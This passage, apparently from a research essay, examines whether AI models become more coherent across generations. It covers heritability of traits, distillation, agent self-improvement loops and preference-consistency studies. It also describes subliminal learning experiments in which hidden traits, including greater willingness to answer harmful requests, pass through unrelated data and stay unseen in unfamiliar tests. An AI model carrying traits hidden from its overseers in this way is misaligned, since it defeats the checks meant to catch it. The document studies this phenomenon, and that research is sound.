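| Meta-Harness | 74.8% | 52.8% |
| EvoSkill | 78.1% | 37.9% |
| RRSI | 93.6% | 23.7% |

All three used more tokens to improve the agent than to do the tasks. EvoSkill used almost four times as many. It used 182 million tokens to do the 89 tasks and 497 million just to retest old versions.

A much simpler method matched or beat the accuracy of all three loops and used 66 to 71 percent fewer tokens on average. After every four tasks, the agent revised a short note to itself about what had gone wrong and adopted the new note without testing it. This involves no selection, because there is only ever one note. If these results hold more widely, developers could save money by replacing selection with learning, and fast improvement would then bring few effective generations.

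But the sequences had at most 105 tasks. A company that runs an agent on millions of tasks can spread the cost of testing over all of them, so even a small gain per task could justify extensive testing.

Testing candidates takes time as well as money. AIDE² got through a candidate about every two hours because its tests were short. If every candidate had to finish a two-week project, one line of descent could pass through at most 26 generations a year, even with enough chips to test all candidates at once. That is still many more than a flagship lineage gets, and tests of that length are the most likely to penalise an agent that keeps changing its mind.

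The alternative is to merge changes to an agent without first testing them on tasks. ELITE, a system from November 2026, makes several variants of an agent, reads their code to see which changes are compatible, and merges those into the next version. According to an overview on the Chinese site Huxiu, it scored 85.6 percent on a harder version of SWE-bench, compared with 86.7 for the Darwin Gödel Machine and 88.3 for the Huxley-Gödel Machine. It finished about 8.8 times faster than the first and 3.2 times faster than the second. But such a loop doesn't select against an agent that wavers on long projects unless the flaw is visible in its code.

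## Whether coherence is passed on to the next generation

The worked cases use an invented heritability of 0.3. The calculated gains are proportional to heritability, so its true value matters as much as the number of generations.

### The parent-successor slope

To measure heritability, a researcher would give the same coherence test to several parent models and their successors, then fit a straight line to the pairs of scores. The slope of that line estimates the heritability. It equals the covariance between the parents' and successors' scores, divided by the variance of the parents' scores.

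Suppose five models and their successors score as follows:

| | | | | | |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Parent** | 40 | 45 | 50 | 55 | 60 |
| **Successor** | 52 | 50 | 55 | 57 | 56 |

The parents average 50, and the squares of their differences from 50 add up to 250. Multiplying each difference by the successor's score gives −520, −250, 0, 285 and 560, which add up to 75. The slope is 75/250, or 0.3, so a parent 10 points above average tends to have a successor 3 points above the successors' average. The successors average 54, which is 4 points higher than the parents, but this general rise doesn't affect the slope because adding the same number to every successor's score moves the line up without tilting it.

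The slope can be steep even when models inherit nothing from their parents. Suppose developer A's two parent models score 55 and 65, and both of their successors score 60. Developer B's parents score 35 and 45, and both successors score 40. The choice of parent made no difference at either developer. Yet a line fitted to all four pairs has a slope of 0.8, because A is better than B at making coherent models.

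Pooling several years has a similar effect if coherence rises with general capability. For example, parents might score 35 and 45 in the first year, 45 and 55 in the second, and 55 and 65 in the third. If successors score 50, 60 and 70 in those years whichever parent they come from, the slope across all three years is 0.73. Shared data can also mislead. A parent and its successor may be alike because both learned from a data set that the developer would have used anyway.

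The slope of 0.8 does mean something if customers are choosing between companies. If A drives B out of business, the average model becomes more coherent. But it's the wrong number for a developer choosing among its own candidates. (Noise in the test has the opposite effect. If half the variance in the parents' scores is measurement error, the slope comes out at half its true value.)

A developer could avoid most of these problems by building successors from both the winning and the losing candidate, using the same data, code and compute, and checking whether the successors differ. Biologists do something similar when they swap chicks between nests to separate the effects of parentage from those of upbringing.

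### Continued training of the same weights

When a developer continues training an existing model, the successor starts as an exact copy. How much of the original's coherence it keeps depends on how much the further training changes the model.

In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) fine-tuned two pretrained models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, each on its own instruction data and on the other's. They then measured 32 cognitive biases, some of which are failures of coherence, such as preferring a treatment with a "90% survival rate" to one with a "10% mortality rate". Models with the same pretrained base had more similar patterns of bias than models that shared only their fine-tuning data. This suggests that successive models built on one base keep much of its pattern of incoherence, and that replacing the base changes the pattern.

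Whether further training erases a trait it targets directly can depend on the training method. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, trained eleven copies of a model to side with American Democrats or Republicans on survey questions, to different degrees. They then trained the copies further on various mixtures of the two parties' opinions. With *supervised fine-tuning*, which trains a model on example answers, a roughly balanced mixture brought all eleven copies back to neutral. With *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers, a balanced mixture left their leanings almost unchanged. In effect, the heritability of political leaning was near 0 with supervised fine-tuning and near 1 with DPO.

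A trait can even grow as it passes down. Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, gave models traits such as superstitious optimism and repeatedly trained them on their own output. When the same weights went through round after round of DPO, with the latest model's answers as the better ones, traits often became stronger each time. When each round restarted from the original model, they mostly held steady or faded. The seven traits didn't include stable preferences. (The paper does report a "coherence" score, but it rates the quality of the text.)

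### Distillation

In distillation, the student can have different weights from its teacher, and it can inherit traits only through the teacher's outputs. Liu and colleagues also used their politically slanted models as teachers. The students came from three model families and trained on tasks with no opinion questions, but they still picked up their teachers' leanings.

*Imprinting* (2026) describes students that acquired a skill and a disposition together. Some teachers would accept harm to get a job done, and others avoided it. On a test of that trade-off, students generally moved toward their own teacher's disposition, but two other safety tests showed no consistent pattern. A slope for coherence could depend just as much on which test is used.

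Distillation into a new network also loses a lot. *Self-Replicating Language Models* describes distilling a small pretrained model, Qwen3-0.6B, into a child that started with random weights. After training on 2 billion tokens of its parent's text, the child had about a third of the parent's advantage over guessing on seven benchmarks. It agreed with its parent most on text like the parent's unprompted writing, and less on text less like it. If a model rarely writes about long projects unprompted, a child trained this way might learn little of its parent's behavior on them.

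One result suggests that distillation could nevertheless raise coherence. In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) tested whether models keep choosing an option at least as often when it gets better. GPT-5.4-Mini passed in 74.3 percent of cases and the larger GPT-5.4 in 58.6 percent. With reasoning switched off, GPT-5.4-Mini passed in 54.1 percent and GPT-5.4 in 41.3 percent. Ajayi and colleagues conjecture that distilling small models from larger ones makes the small models more coherent.

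The conjecture is worth testing, but the comparison doesn't measure heritability. Heritability is the slope of students' coherence against their teachers' coherence, which can't be estimated from a single pair of models. If distillation added 16 points to every student's score, that would be a change in transmission in the Price equation, and students of coherent teachers might still be no more coherent than students of incoherent ones.

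It's also uncertain whether distillation caused the difference. That explanation assumes Mini learned from GPT-5.4 or a similar model, and the two models' training could differ in many other ways. The smallest model in the family, GPT-5.4-Nano, doesn't fit the pattern. It scored 58.2 percent with reasoning, about the same as GPT-5.4, and only 25.3 percent without it.

Coherence might plausibly be passed on if a student copies its teacher's usual choices and misses its occasional lapses. Gilestro's digit-drawing network did concentrate on its parent's most common outputs. But the two networks in his experiments that generate sequences, as language models do, spread their outputs more widely than their parents had. A proper test would take several teachers that differ in coherence, distil each into an identical student by the same recipe, and calculate the slope of student coherence against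 teacher coherence.

### Training data that the parent wrote

Developers often use an older model to write training data for a new one. If the old model writes out careful, consistent decisions, the new one can learn from them in the ordinary way. But models can also pass on traits through text that has no visible connection to them, which is called *subliminal learning*. Cloud and colleagues reported it in 2025. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated the basic experiment:

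1. Tell a teacher model that it loves cats, and have it continue sequences of numbers.
2. Throw out every answer that contains anything except numbers.
3. Fine-tune a fresh copy of the same model on 10,000 of the remaining answers, without mentioning cats.
4. Ask the student for its favourite animal. It says "cat" much more often than before.

The effect occurs with text as well as numbers. *You Didn't Have to Say it like That* (2026) describes preferences that passed through accurate paraphrases of unrelated text. The student may also acquire a related trait in addition to the teacher's own, as *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) found with colour preferences.

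König, Kazmi and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation*, made teacher models more willing to answer harmful requests, then trained student models only on the teachers' harmless answers. The transfer ratio, roughly the share of the teacher's altered behaviour that appears in the student, was 0.25 to 0.32 for Llama-2 and up to 0.61 for Qwen2.5. These ratios are among the closest things to a heritability measured in language models, though they are for an unwanted behaviour and only one step from teacher to student.

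Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, followed a trait for ten generations. They trained a model to favor owls, had it write numbers, and trained a fresh copy of the original model on those numbers. Each new copy then wrote the numbers used to train the next. The original owl-trained models mentioned owls in every answer about animals. The first generation trained on numbers did so 55.6 percent of the time, and the tenth still did so 21.1 percent of the time. After the first generation, each one kept on average about 90 percent of the previous one's rate.

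That is probably higher than in a typical lineage, because Vo and colleagues chose two of their three teachers for producing plenty of usable data. They had trained eight teachers that differed only in their random seeds. All eight preferred owls equally strongly, but the share of their output that passed the numbers-only filter ranged from 1.5 to 96.5 percent. A lineage whose teacher answered mostly in words ended at the first step.

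A student can also carry a trait without showing it. When Vo and colleagues removed the model's standard opening instructions, the tenth generation never mentioned owls. But its internal activity had shifted in the direction of the teachers that favored owls, and adding that shift to the original model made it mention owls. Nief and colleagues found the same dependence on context. One group of students named wolves in 50.4 percent of answers with the instructions used in their training and in 12.9 percent without them. The rate before training was 8.9 percent. So a coherence test in an unfamiliar setting could miss inherited coherence.

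Nief and colleagues consider the effect fragile. In their experiments it appeared only with *low-rank* fine-tuning, which trains a small set of added weights, and disappeared when they trained all the weights. But Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, produced it while training all the weights of a very small model, so low-rank training isn't strictly necessary.

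### When the base model changes

Subliminal learning matters less for flagship models if it works only between copies of the same base. Several experiments suggest that this is nearly true when the data are numbers or other unrelated answers:

- *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports no transfer of animal preferences between OLMo and Qwen models in either direction.
- In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a model got better at counting letters by training on unrelated answers from a copy of itself that had learned the skill. A student from the Nemotron family didn't. It scored 9.5 percent, and a control student scored 9.3.
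- *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) describes two students that trained on the same million number sequences from a cat-loving Qwen model. The Qwen student named cats in 57 to 80 percent of its answers, and the Llama student in only a few percent, up from none.

*Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) offers an explanation. A preference slightly changes which numbers a model writes, in a way that depends on the model's internal structure. Training on those numbers can pass the preference to a student only if the student's own structure links numbers to preferences in the same way, which is likely only if both models started from the same weights.

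Tang and colleagues separately tested two things that a new pretraining run changes, the random starting weights and the order of the pretraining data. They passed animal preferences through numbers between small Pythia models that differ in one or both.

| Teacher and student | Students that beat every control | Median gain among those students (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 |
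| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 |

Shared starting weights aren't necessary, but very little is passed on without them. A new flagship normally starts from new random weights and sees different data, as in the bottom row. The drop was smaller in a second family of models, where the median gain fell from 9.6 points to 2.5.

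However, the gap between same-model and different-model pairs mostly disappeared when Tang and colleagues trained students on the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token instead of on text. A preference for bears passed from teacher to student in 26 of 30 pairs of different models. A company distilling its old flagship model into its new one has access to these probabilities, which outsiders usually can't see.

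All of this concerns single preferences. Coherence is a relation among many choices, and it's hard to see how a list of numbers would convey it. A student model might inherit each of its teacher's preferences too weakly for them to be coherent together.

### Code, specifications and tests

A model pretrained from scratch doesn't inherit the old model's weights, but the developer still has its code, training recipes and documents. If coherence depends mainly on those, it could carry over to the next flagship model.

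Some evidence suggests that coherence is passed on. In the test by Ajayi and colleagues, the pretrained version of GLM-4.5 scored 10.1 percent and the post-trained version scored 79.5 percent with reasoning off. The pretrained version was scored differently, so the size of the gap is unreliable. Still, the gap suggests that post-training produces much of a model's coherence, and a team that reuses a good post-training recipe could produce it again on a new base. This fits the finding by Itzhak and colleagues if the base mostly determines where a model is inconsistent and post-training determines how inconsistent it is overall.

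A recipe contributes to heritability only if the candidates used different recipes and the developer reuses the winner's. If every candidate used the same recipe, choosing among them doesn't change which recipe is passed on. If the developer rewrites post-training, inheritance through the recipe also starts over.

A *behaviour specification*, a document that sets out how a company wants its models to behave, is an extreme case. The text passes to the next model without error, and it could make models more coherent by giving them one consistent set of goals. But if all of a company's candidates train on the same document, it adds nothing to heritability. Similarly, children inherit the genes for five fingers, but almost everyone has those genes, so most differences in the number of fingers people have come from accidents. A specification would matter for selection only between companies, or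 between candidates trained on different drafts.

Reusing a test can make models alike even if they inherit nothing from each other. Ajayi and colleagues suggest using their measure as a reward in training. If a developer trained every new model until it did well on that measure, successors would score highly regardless of their parent. Measured coherence would be high in every generation, and the parent-successor slope within that company would be close to zero.

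### Several parents, and data that disappear

A new model often learns from several older ones, and two coherent parents can produce an incoherent model. In population-genetic experiments that Gilestro published in September 2026, pairs of language models learned opposite conventions for ambiguous requests such as "sort this list", which doesn't specify ascending or descending order. Each parent followed its own convention reasonably consistently, scoring 0.23 to 0.25, but the models he made by merging their weights scored between 0.02 and 0.16 on those requests. Models that had merely trained for a long time on different tasks merged without trouble.

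Preferences could conflict in the same way. If one parent reliably puts speed before caution and the other does the reverse, each is coherent, but a model built from both may switch between the two. Asking both parents the same questions before the merge would give some warning of such conflicts. In Gilestro's experiments, the number of disagreements between the parents predicted how much a merge would hurt (a correlation of 0.45), but the distance between their weights did not.

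Repeated merging did more damage. Over six generations, lineages that had to merge with a contemporary in every generation fell in accuracy from 0.65 to 0.27, while lineages that never merged finished at about 0.80. Lineages that instead merged with their own ancestor from three generations earlier, which shared all their conventions, finished at 0.66.

Screening the offspring prevented the collapse, although screening protects only what the test measures. Lineages finished at 0.79 when any merge that scored worse than the unchanged parent could be rejected. On hard tasks, making several merges with different weights and keeping the best also beat using a blend fixed in advance, even in a case where the fixed blend failed badly.

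Lineages can also lose a trait because examples of it drop out of the training data. Gilestro treats each generation's data as a random sample of its parent's output plus *m* real examples. When *m* is small compared with the size of the sample, the lineage settles at about 2*m*/(2*m* + 1) of the variety in the real data. One real example per generation preserves about two-thirds of the variety and ten preserve about 95 percent, however large the training set is.

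Any particular rare behaviour is much more easily lost. If it appears in one real example in ten thousand, a generation trained on ten thousand real examples has only a 63 percent chance of seeing it. Accounts of someone sticking to a plan through weeks of setbacks may well be that rare. A lineage of models trained mostly on its own output could lose them while its training data still look varied.

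### Heredity in very small networks

*Self-Replicating Language Models*, from November 2026, shows heritable variation most directly. Each "organism" has a genome, a short program that builds a small neural network and trains it to output the program's own text. The network's output becomes the child's genome, and any errors are mutations. The networks have about 10,000 to 1.2 million parameters, far fewer than any commercial language model.

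Over three generations, 14 or 15 of every 20 offspring were perfect copies. Most mutations broke the program, so Hintze, who ran the study, added comments that the computer copies but never runs. In one organism's comment, "ever" turned into "evs.", and all 20 of that organism's offspring had the same error, as did all 20 offspring of one of them. When a population of 100 poor copiers then competed for computing time, selection raised the share of perfect copies from 5.5 to 92 percent within 16 generations, as expected.

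Traits that didn't affect survival decayed. One lineage carried 100 facts that had no effect on which offspring Hintze kept, and after 300 steps, mutations had altered 26 of them. Coherence could decay in the same way in a line of AI agents that rewrite their own code, if no test depends on it.

In another version of the experiment, organisms copied and mutated their weights directly. Twelve populations stopped evolving because they acquired a mutation that switched off all further mutation.

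### Heritability on the four clocks

Nobody seems to have published a parent-successor slope for coherence. The evidence on other traits suggests an order, but the entries below are guesses.

| Clock | Probable heritability of coherence | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Checkpoints | Close to 1 | The child starts with its parent's exact weights, and there is little training in between |
| Agents with scaffolds | High until the team replaces the model or the scaffold | Most of the code and usually the whole model stay the same |
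| Post-trained releases | Anywhere from low to high | The weights carry over, but further training may overwrite them |
| Flagship models | Low, unless the team carries forward a recipe that made the winner coherent | The weights start again from random values |

High heritability doesn't guarantee a large response, because candidates that inherit nearly everything from the same parent tend to be nearly identical. Suppose flagship candidates differ in coherence by a standard deviation of 1 and have a heritability of 0.1, while branches from one checkpoint differ by only 0.1 but have a heritability of 0.9. With the selection from the earlier example (the best of ten candidates, with ρ = 0.2), both gain about 0.03 per generation. Branches gain more over the same period only because a developer can run many more rounds of them.

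Most of that lead disappears when the next flagship arrives. After 25 rounds of branching, the line would have gained about 0.7 standard deviations. If a new flagship inherits a tenth of that, it starts 0.07 standard deviations ahead, and the developer has to start selecting among branches again.

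## Whether more successful systems are more coherent

Even if successors inherit coherence faithfully, selection increases it only when the systems developers keep are more coherent than the ones they drop. There are theoretical reasons to expect this, and several groups have tested whether more capable models are more coherent.

### Three routes to coherence

Wasteful preferences don't go away just because they are wasteful. *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (Grace, 2021) lists three ways the waste could lead to change. An agent might notice the problem and reform itself. Its makers might make it more coherent, by design or through a selection procedure that rewards success. Or coherent agents might have an advantage when they compete with incoherent ones.

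Grace's example of self-reform is an assistant that buys someone a gym membership for $5 a week. It upgrades to a $7 membership with morning classes, then saves $1 a week by agreeing that the person will use the gym only in the evenings. It now pays $6 for something no better than the original membership. Grace argues that if the assistant really just wants a good membership and more money, and weighs the two differently in each comparison, it has a reason to change. She thinks this is true even though an outsider could always say that the assistant wanted exactly this series of purchases, as with the robot that twitches on the floor.

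An agent that reforms itself can become more coherent without a new model generation, because it can rewrite its own instructions within hours. Deliberate design needs only one new generation, because engineers who know how to make a model more coherent can do it in the next one. Competition can start with the systems already on sale, as customers switch to more coherent agents, but this can't produce a system more coherent than the best one available. Going further takes repeated rounds of building new systems from the winners. A developer's own selection procedure also requires such rounds.

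Faster generations therefore strengthen selection much more than they strengthen self-reform or design. Automated research could also speed up self-reform and design by supplying agents that are better at finding their own faults and at training models, but this effect wouldn't depend on the number of generations.

Grace says nobody knows how strong these incentives are. They evidently haven't made humans coherent in hundreds of thousands of years. She adds that evolution may even have favoured some apparent incoherence, because hypocrisy can benefit a social animal.

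### Thornley's objection

All three routes assume that an incoherent agent risks losing something. The philosopher Elliott Thornley, writing as EJT in *There are no coherence theorems*, argues that no theorem shows the common claim that an agent must either maximise *expected utility* (the average value of the outcomes, weighted by their probabilities) or risk choosing a *dominated* option, one that is worse in some way the agent cares about and better in none.

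People most often cite von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, that an agent can be described as maximising expected utility if and only if its preferences satisfy four axioms. This theorem is not about losses. Dutch book arguments do concern guaranteed losses, but they constrain an agent's beliefs, not its preferences. The complete class theorem concerns dominated policies, but it assumes two of the four axioms.

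One of those two is *completeness*, which requires that for any two options, the agent either prefers one or is indifferent between them. Thornley's counterexample is a choice between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album. Someone might prefer neither. If they were indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make them prefer it, just as adding a dollar to one of two ten-dollar pots would make them prefer that pot. But they may well still have no preference after the dollar is added. In that case, they have a *preferential gap*, and their preferences are incomplete.

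A gap can lead the person to lose money, but nothing in their preferences forces them to. Suppose they hold the egg and a dollar. They have no preference between that and the album, so they might swap. They also have no preference between the album and the egg alone, so they might swap again and lose the dollar. Thornley shows that they can avoid every trap of this kind by never choosing an option worse than one they have already turned down. Having traded the egg and the dollar for the album, they would keep the album, because the egg alone is worse than what they gave up.

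He also proves that the policy never requires an agent to act against its preferences if the agent knows which trades are coming, plans ahead and has no circular preferences. Such an agent gives up an option only if at least one outcome it could still reach isn't worse. Suppose two outcomes remain, and the policy rules one out because it is worse than the option the agent gave up. The other outcome can't be worse than the one ruled out, because then both would be worse than that option and the agent wouldn't have given it up.

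Gustafsson, whose money pumps show how circular preferences cause losses, replies that what it is rational to choose now can't depend on options that are no longer available. Thornley answers that this is a claim about rationality, whereas the argument about AI is a prediction. An advanced system might well take account of options it turned down if doing so protects it.

Thornley's proof doesn't help Gustafsson's job candidate, whose preferences run in a circle. It suggests that selection against waste could remove circular preferences from AI systems but leave gaps in their preferences. The surviving agents would behave consistently without having a single ranking of everything. The policy also requires an agent to remember earlier offers, so one that loses its record of them partway through a project couldn't follow it.

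Some readers of the post objected that the theorems are still relevant to coherence, despite what they fail to prove. One asked for a realistic example of a highly intelligent and economically useful system with incomplete preferences, and pointed out that a powerful AI could violate the axioms in a way that never comes up. Thornley said this was different from his own objection, which is about whether a losing situation must exist at all. But the reader's point may matter more for selection, because selection acts only on losses that happen.

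### When something exploits the weakness

The blog post *Agency and Coherence* considers how often such losses happen, starting from a population of simple replicators with random reflexes. Some turn A into B, B into C and C back into A, so they make less progress than replicators whose reflexes all push the same way. In a lifeless environment this is only a mild handicap, because traps arise only by chance. Once coherent agents exist, they can seek out the incoherent ones and live off them, which makes selection against incoherence much stronger.

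Developers mostly train each model alone, with no rival trying to exploit it, so the pressure to be coherent is weaker, according to the post, though it can still add up. That could change as agents do more buying and negotiating for people. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (Buchanan and Foster, 2026) points out that the losses from an agent's circular choices would fall on the person it represents. Customers and the developer would notice those losses, and the developer might fix the fault directly without waiting for selection.

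A comment on the post describes a case in which slight incoherence helps an agent win a race. One agent takes 1 unit of time per step and is never incoherent. The other takes 0.99 units per step, but 1 percent of its steps are incoherent. If a single incoherent step loses the race, the faster agent still wins more often than not on tasks of up to 68 steps, because 0.99⁶⁸ is just over one half. On a task of 500 steps, it would win less than 1 percent of the time. A developer that keeps the winners would therefore select against coherence if the races are short and for it if they are long.

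### Three properties with one name

Researchers use "coherence" for at least three properties: reliability on long tasks, consistent stated preferences, and pursuit of one goal across situations. A system can have any of them without the others. A payroll program may run reliably for years and have no preferences. A model might rank hundreds of outcomes without a contradiction and still be unreliable on a two-day project. A swindler pursues one goal, money, while stating different preferences to different victims.

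Most of the evidence concerns stated preferences and reliability. The pursuit of one goal, which matters most to the worry about AI, is the hardest property to test.

### Consistent preferences

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, wrote 500 short descriptions of possible outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property. They repeatedly asked 23 models which of two outcomes they would prefer, swapping the order of the options to cancel out any habit of picking the first. They then checked sets of three outcomes for circular preferences, in which a model prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. A model that answered at random would have circular preferences in a quarter of all sets, since two of the eight possible patterns of answers are circular. The rate fell as models scored higher on a test of general knowledge, and in the largest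 models it was below 1 percent.

Larger models' preferences were also more alike. Mazeika and colleagues suspect this is because their pretraining data overlaps. If the same data also makes preferences more consistent, little of that consistency comes from selection between finished models.

A model can state a preference without acting on it, so Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, had 20 models do the work they chose. Each model saw 900 pairs of questions, mostly from Quora, and answered the one it picked in each pair. In another experiment, the models chose between professional tasks from the GDPval benchmark and began work on the ones they picked. On the Quora questions, more capable models tended to be more consistent, with a correlation of −0.67 between a model's capability and its rate of circular choices.

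Some of this trend comes from *position bias*, a tendency to choose an option because of where it appears. In the professional tasks, Llama 3.3 70B favoured the first option by a factor of 257. Because the order was random, a bias that strong can make a model's choices inconsistent and circular. When Wang and colleagues left out the models with strong position bias, the correlation on the Quora questions weakened to −0.60. Ranking the models instead of using their exact scores gave −0.43, which could easily be chance with 14 models. On the professional tasks, the correlation without the biased models was −0.25 (p = 0.42).

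Wang and colleagues consider the unfiltered results more representative, because a model that contradicts itself is incoherent whatever the cause. That's fair as a description of behaviour, but position bias is a narrow fault that a scaffold could largely correct by asking every question in both orders. If position bias accounts for much of the trend, removing it doesn't require faster model generations.

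The trend is also about as strong with a model's release date (−0.69) as with its capability, so anything that changed between older and newer models could be responsible. Reasoning before answering is one candidate. On the professional tasks, models that reason had an average position bias about a quarter as large as that of models that don't.

Ajayi and colleagues made the test harder by varying the statements. They built 100 "ladders", each with seven versions of a statement ranging from least to most desirable, and had models compare every version with 30 unrelated statements, 20 times each. Averaged across 16 model configurations, models chose the ladder statement at least as often with each step up in only 59.5 percent of cases. The best score was 80.1 percent, for Opus 4.6 with reasoning. When models compared two versions from the same ladder directly, they chose the better one 97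 percent of the time, so confusion about which version is better doesn't explain the low scores.

In Wang and colleagues' study, coherence didn't rise steadily with size or capability. Llama 3.1 8B, the least capable model, scored 60.0 percent. GPT-5.4, one of the two most capable, scored slightly lower, even with reasoning. Reasoning lowered GLM-4.5's score by about 9 points.

The test is very strict, since a dip of one answer in twenty anywhere along the ladder counts as a failure. But it is also lenient, in that a model would pass perfectly if it chose the ladder statement every time, whatever the version. Opus 4.6's choices changed notably little between versions. Only 58 percent of its results with reasoning showed a statistically significant trend, compared with 86 percent for GPT-5.4-Nano without reasoning, which scored far lower on the test. Opus may have scored high partly because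 it ignored the differences between versions.

Coherence also varied by subject. On statements about life and species, models averaged 68 percent without reasoning and 89 percent with it. On personal freedom, the averages were 38 and 39 percent. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that models reproduce real disagreements in their training texts. A developer that tested coherence on one subject could therefore select for coherence that doesn't extend to others.

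Large models seem to have a stable rough ranking of options but to be inconsistent about small differences, which would reconcile these results. Buchanan and Foster had 12 models choose between investments with different returns and risks, and the models ranked them with almost no circles. But moving an option to another position, or adding one plainly worse than an existing option, changed how strongly the models preferred one investment to another. Such shifts reverse a choice only when two options are nearly tied. A parrot and a change in property law are rarely close in value, so few circles appear. Neighbouring steps on a ladder differ only slightly, so small shifts show up as dips.

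### Reliability on long tasks

In *The Hot Mess of AI*, the best-known study of errors on long tasks, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) gave models each question at least 30 times. They split the errors into *bias*, the consistent part, as when a model gives the same wrong answer every time, and *variance*, the part that changes between attempts. They call variance's share of the total error *error-incoherence*.

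The share of error due to variance rose as models reasoned longer or took more actions, meaning their errors became less consistent. This was true on science questions, coding tasks and safety questions. It was also true within a single question, when Hägele and colleagues compared the longer half of a model's attempts with the shorter half. The effect of model size was mixed. In the Qwen3 family, larger models had a lower share of error due to variance on easy questions and a higher one on the hardest, though that rise was noisy. Hägele and colleagues conclude that when advanced AI fails at complex work, the failures are likely to resemble industrial accidents more than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

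RobertM's reply, *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* (2026), objects mainly to the measure. Error-incoherence is the share of a model's error that comes from variance, so it can rise while a model gets more consistent. Suppose an older model has 6 units of error from bias and 4 from variance, and a newer one has 0.2 and 0.8. Error-incoherence has doubled from 40 to 80 percent, although the newer model's answers vary only a fifth as much. RobertM notes that in most of the experiments the share stayed level or fell as models grew. One of the study's authors accepted some of the criticism and said "cross-sample error-consistency" would be a more precise name for what they had measured.

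A second reply, *another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper* (2026), explains the effect of length differently. A long chain of reasoning can plausibly justify more of the possible answers than a short one can, so the extra variance may come from the questions and have little to do with the models. The correlation with length would still be real, but it wouldn't show that models pursue a goal less consistently as they work.

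Other evidence suggests that errors are often quite systematic. *Beyond pass@1* (Khanal, Tao and Zhou, 2026) cites an older test of customer-service tasks in which GPT-4o succeeded on a single attempt 61 percent of the time and on eight attempts in a row 25 percent of the time. If every attempt at every task had the same independent 61 percent chance of success, the second figure would have been about 2 percent, so GPT-4o must have handled some tasks reliably and others badly.

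Within a single run, mistakes also cause further mistakes. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) classifies 6,967 mistakes by agents on long tasks. Execution errors, such as rerunning a failed command unchanged, made up 45 percent of them. About a third of these execution errors were original faults, and the rest resulted from earlier problems. An agent could therefore look chaotic for hours because of one early mistake, even if its goal never changed.

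More capable models can do longer tasks. Khanal and colleagues cite METR's finding that the length of task models can complete 50% of the time doubled every seven months from 2019 to 2024. But a model that can do a long task may not do it dependably. In their own study, ten open models made more than 23,000 attempts at tasks that would take a person from a few minutes to over two hours. On software tasks, the average score with partial credit fell from 0.90 on the shortest to 0.44 on the longest. On document processing, it barely fell, from 0.74 to 0.71.

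Several models changed rank between medium and very long tasks, so a developer that chose a model by its results on medium tasks could easily have passed over the most reliable candidate. The strongest models also had the most "meltdowns", in up to 19 percent of runs, which Khanal and colleagues attribute to their more ambitious strategies. That finding needs some caution because they detect a meltdown by a sudden increase in the variety of tools an agent uses over five steps. This method would miss an agent stuck on one command, and it might count an agent that had sensibly begun a more varied stage of work.

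Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models released over two years in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*. They measured whether agents behave the same way on repeated runs, cope with reworded instructions and faulty tools, and predict their own failures. These scores improved only slightly, while accuracy rose much more. Their measure of consistent outcomes ignores ability by design, so an agent that fails a task every time gets a perfect score for consistency on that task. If developers had been selecting strongly for this kind of consistency, one would expect more improvement.

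### One goal across situations

*Utility Engineering* comes closest to testing whether models act on their stated preferences. Mazeika and colleagues asked open questions, such as which painting from a particular museum a model would save from a fire, and checked whether the model named the one it had ranked highest. The largest models did so more than 60 percent of the time. This suggests a real link between preferences and choices, but naming a painting is very different from pursuing a goal for months as an agent.

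Wang and colleagues found dispositions that developers probably never intended. More capable models were more inclined to choose the shorter version of tedious work. Nearly all the models preferred reflective questions, like the ones they wrote about when given free time, to questions from real people. These findings make it more plausible that consistent preferences can arise without anyone choosing them. But a system can have many stable preferences, such as a dislike of tedium, without organising its behaviour around any one aim.

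Systems may not need a single aim to succeed. A commenter on RobertM's post distinguishes the ability to put many parts to work from how well those parts fit together. Google can do far more now than when it had fewer than ten employees, but its activities probably serve a single purpose less well. A model that learned a thousand new skills might change in the same way. If so, selection for capability could produce agents that accomplish more but are harder to describe by any one goal.

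### What users and developers reward

| Property | What favours it | What favours the opposite |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability on long tasks | Customers who need finished projects they don't have to check | Creative work, where people may want a different approach each time |
| Consistent stated preferences | Trade and negotiation, where others can exploit contradictions | Users who like a model to agree with them |
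| One goal across situations | Organisations that give an agent a standing aim for months | Millions of users who want the same model to pursue their own, different aims |

Demand for reliability is the clearest source of selection for coherence. Rabanser and colleagues cite an Anthropic study of more than 80,000 people in which unreliability was the most common concern about AI. Customers will notice if a model handles "cancel my subscription" but not "end my plan", though few will ever check whether its preferences among 500 outcomes are circular.

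The market often rewards models that adapt their goals to the user. A retired teacher and a 25-year-old engineer may want very different investments, and a model that applied its own attitude to risk to both would serve at least one of them badly. The 12 models Buchanan and Foster tested were all risk-averse by default, to different degrees. Buchanan and Foster then fine-tuned an open model to several preset levels of risk aversion, and its choices closely matched the targets. A company could use this method to sell each client an adviser with that client's preferences built in.

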